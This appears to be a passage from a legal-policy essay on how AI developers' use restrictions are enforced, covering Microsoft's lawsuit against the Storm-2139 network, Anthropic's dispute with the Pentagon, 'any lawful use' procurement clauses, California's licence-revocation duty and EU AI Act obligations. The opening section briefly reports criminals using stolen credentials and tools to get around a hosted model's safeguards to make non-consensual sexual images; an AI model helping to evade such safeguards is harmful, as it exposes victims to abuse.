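### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Stolen accounts get past the host's first check on users, because they are registered to innocent customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members collected login credentials that customers had accidentally left exposed in public sources. They used these credentials to enter AI services, including Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, with tools designed to get around the safeguards, and then sold access to others. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in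 Case Against Malicious Use*, the output included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, at first without knowing the defendants' names. In February 2025 it named four developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The amended complaint asked for damages and an injunction. Its claims included racketeering, trespass on Microsoft's computers, interference with Microsoft's contracts, and violations of federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks.

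None of these claims required the defendants to have accepted Microsoft's rules on acceptable use. The hacking and digital-lock laws suit a company that hosts its model, but they give an open-weight developer little help because it has given everyone the file. The case also did not test whether a usage policy is enforceable, since Microsoft could have brought much the same lawsuit if the intruders had used the models for something harmless.

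The early results were good. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the network used. According to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, members of the network began blaming one another after the seizure, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer suspects to police in several countries. Developments since February 2025 are unconfirmed, and damages would be hard to collect from a defendant in Iran.

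### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers have the most difficulty restraining a customer when it is a government they must also obey. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy bans weapons development and most surveillance, but allows the company to agree on different restrictions with government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. By early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had narrowed their disagreement to two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic wanted an assurance that the Pentagon would not use Claude for either. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

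Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government created this label to keep compromised technology out of its systems, and the label bars contractors from using the supplier's products in the military work it covers. On the same day, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed use for all lawful purposes but included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

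The Pentagon made its two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts in March. A federal trial court in California issued a preliminary injunction against the first designation later that month. The second was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. declined to suspend it while the case went on.

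The California court found in March that the first designation was probably unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September the Washington court upheld the second by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a national-security risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, explains that the court also accepted that the Pentagon could act immediately on grounds of urgency.

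The government argued that the risk came from Anthropic's ability to influence its models. Anthropic told the California court that it could not alter or switch off Claude once the model was running on the military's systems. The government's argument is awkward for any developer that relies on hosting to enforce its restrictions, because keeping more control over a model makes it easier for a government to call the developer a risk.

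On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition, in which Anthropic argued that the decision gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the California decision and earlier precedents. Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Whether the court has since ruled on the request is unconfirmed.

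The dispute was about what happens when a customer won't agree to a ban on surveillance, so neither court had to decide whether such a ban binds a customer who has agreed to it. Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the customer, which is the intended result when a buyer rejects a use restriction. But the designation also affected other companies' use of Claude, and a smaller developer might not have survived it. Other developers that sell to governments now have a strong reason to negotiate quietly or concede.

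For a refusal to protect the public, the customer must also be unable to get the same service elsewhere. OpenAI's current policy requires national-security customers to follow its rules on mass domestic surveillance and on human judgement in the use of force. If those rules are as strict in practice as the ones Anthropic wanted, the Pentagon gained little by changing suppliers. Outsiders can't easily check whether they are, because much of the work is classified.

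A government can also make a host cut off users. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had stopped access to a model after the Trump administration called the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned all non-US users.

### Procurement rules that require any lawful use

The Pentagon's demand was part of a wider policy. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar contract clause. It would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose, and barred the systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies.

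The draft also made contractors responsible for the AI companies whose models they use. In a usage policy, a flow-down clause passes the developer's restrictions through the application company to the user. The draft would work in the opposite direction, passing the government's demand for unrestricted use through the contractor to the developer. An application company could then face two contracts that it can't fulfil at once.

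It is unconfirmed whether the agency has adopted the clause, in original or revised form. The clause would bind only suppliers to the federal government, so a city police force such as D could not rely on it. Supporters can reasonably argue that elected officials, not companies, should decide what the state may do. That argument is most convincing where the law already limits the use. Where the law does not yet limit a use, as with cheap AI analysis of data that the state can lawfully buy, a ban in the supplier's contract may be the only limit.

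### California's duty to revoke licences

A statute can give a downstream term the force that a private licence lacks. The California AI Transparency Act does this for one narrow purpose, helping people recognise AI-generated pictures, video and sound. A developer whose publicly available system has more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden mark that identifies the content as AI-generated and offer users a visible label.

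The Act then follows the system downstream in four steps:

1. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the marking function working.
2. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.
3. The licensee must then stop using the system.
4. The state's attorney general, or a city or county lawyer, can sue either company. Developers risk $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, and a court can order a licensee to stop.

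Backing a restriction with a statute solves several of the problems that AI use restrictions have inherited. Developers can no longer choose to ignore a breach they know about. The statute itself requires the licensee to stop, so it matters much less whether anybody owns copyright in the weights. A public lawyer can also act when the developer will not.

The duty is weak because a developer has to act only once it knows about the breach, which gives it a reason not to look. Revocation is also easier to enforce for a hosted model, where the developer can close the account, than for weights on somebody else's computer. A 2025 amendment helps somewhat with open-weight models. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download must not knowingly provide a system that lacks the required marks, though a site that never checks may escape this rule.

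Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as a sign that lawmakers take terms of use too readily at face value. They would prefer statutes that directly separate good uses of AI from bad ones and leave less to private contracts. California's approach is arguably a compromise, because the legislature chose the term and companies only pass it on, but it does not address surveillance, harassment or weapons.

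### The EU AI Act's duties along the chain

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2025, relies less on licences. It gives each company in the supply chain its own duties, based on what that company does.

D's duty is the clearest. The Act bans police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban applies whatever licence came with the camera, even if A never forbade surveillance. D could still analyse recorded footage, but the Act treats that as a high-risk use and requires extra safeguards.

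If C sold cameras that identify people, it would count as the provider of a high-risk system and would have to assess the risks, document the product and allow for human oversight. Article 25 also covers companies that change a product's purpose. If C sells a camera that only counts visitors and a customer converts it to recognise faces, the customer takes on the provider's duties. C must help the customer with technical information unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A use restriction can therefore relieve the company that wrote it of a legal duty, and this small effect depends on neither copyright nor contract.

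Users of high-risk systems must also follow the instructions that come with them. This could turn a restriction into a public obligation, but only if the product's provider includes it in the instructions. C would write the instructions for its cameras and is unlikely to forbid the use its customers buy them for.

The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, must give integrators documentation that includes its acceptable-use policy. Most open-source models are exempt. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the change is large enough, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. Most fine-tuning falls far below this. Cursor said that only a quarter of the total computing for its Composer 2 went into the underlying Kimi model. If so, the later training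 used three times as much computing as the original, well above the threshold.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU ban on real-time biometric identification by police in public, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| EU duties for developers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| California's marking and revocation duties | 2 August 2026, after a delay from 1 January |
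| California's rule for websites that offer models for download | 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as face recognition | Originally 2 August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |

A company that breaks the EU's outright bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether public bodies such as D can be fined. It is unconfirmed whether any authority has imposed a penalty under these EU rules, or whether any developer has revoked a licence under California's rules.
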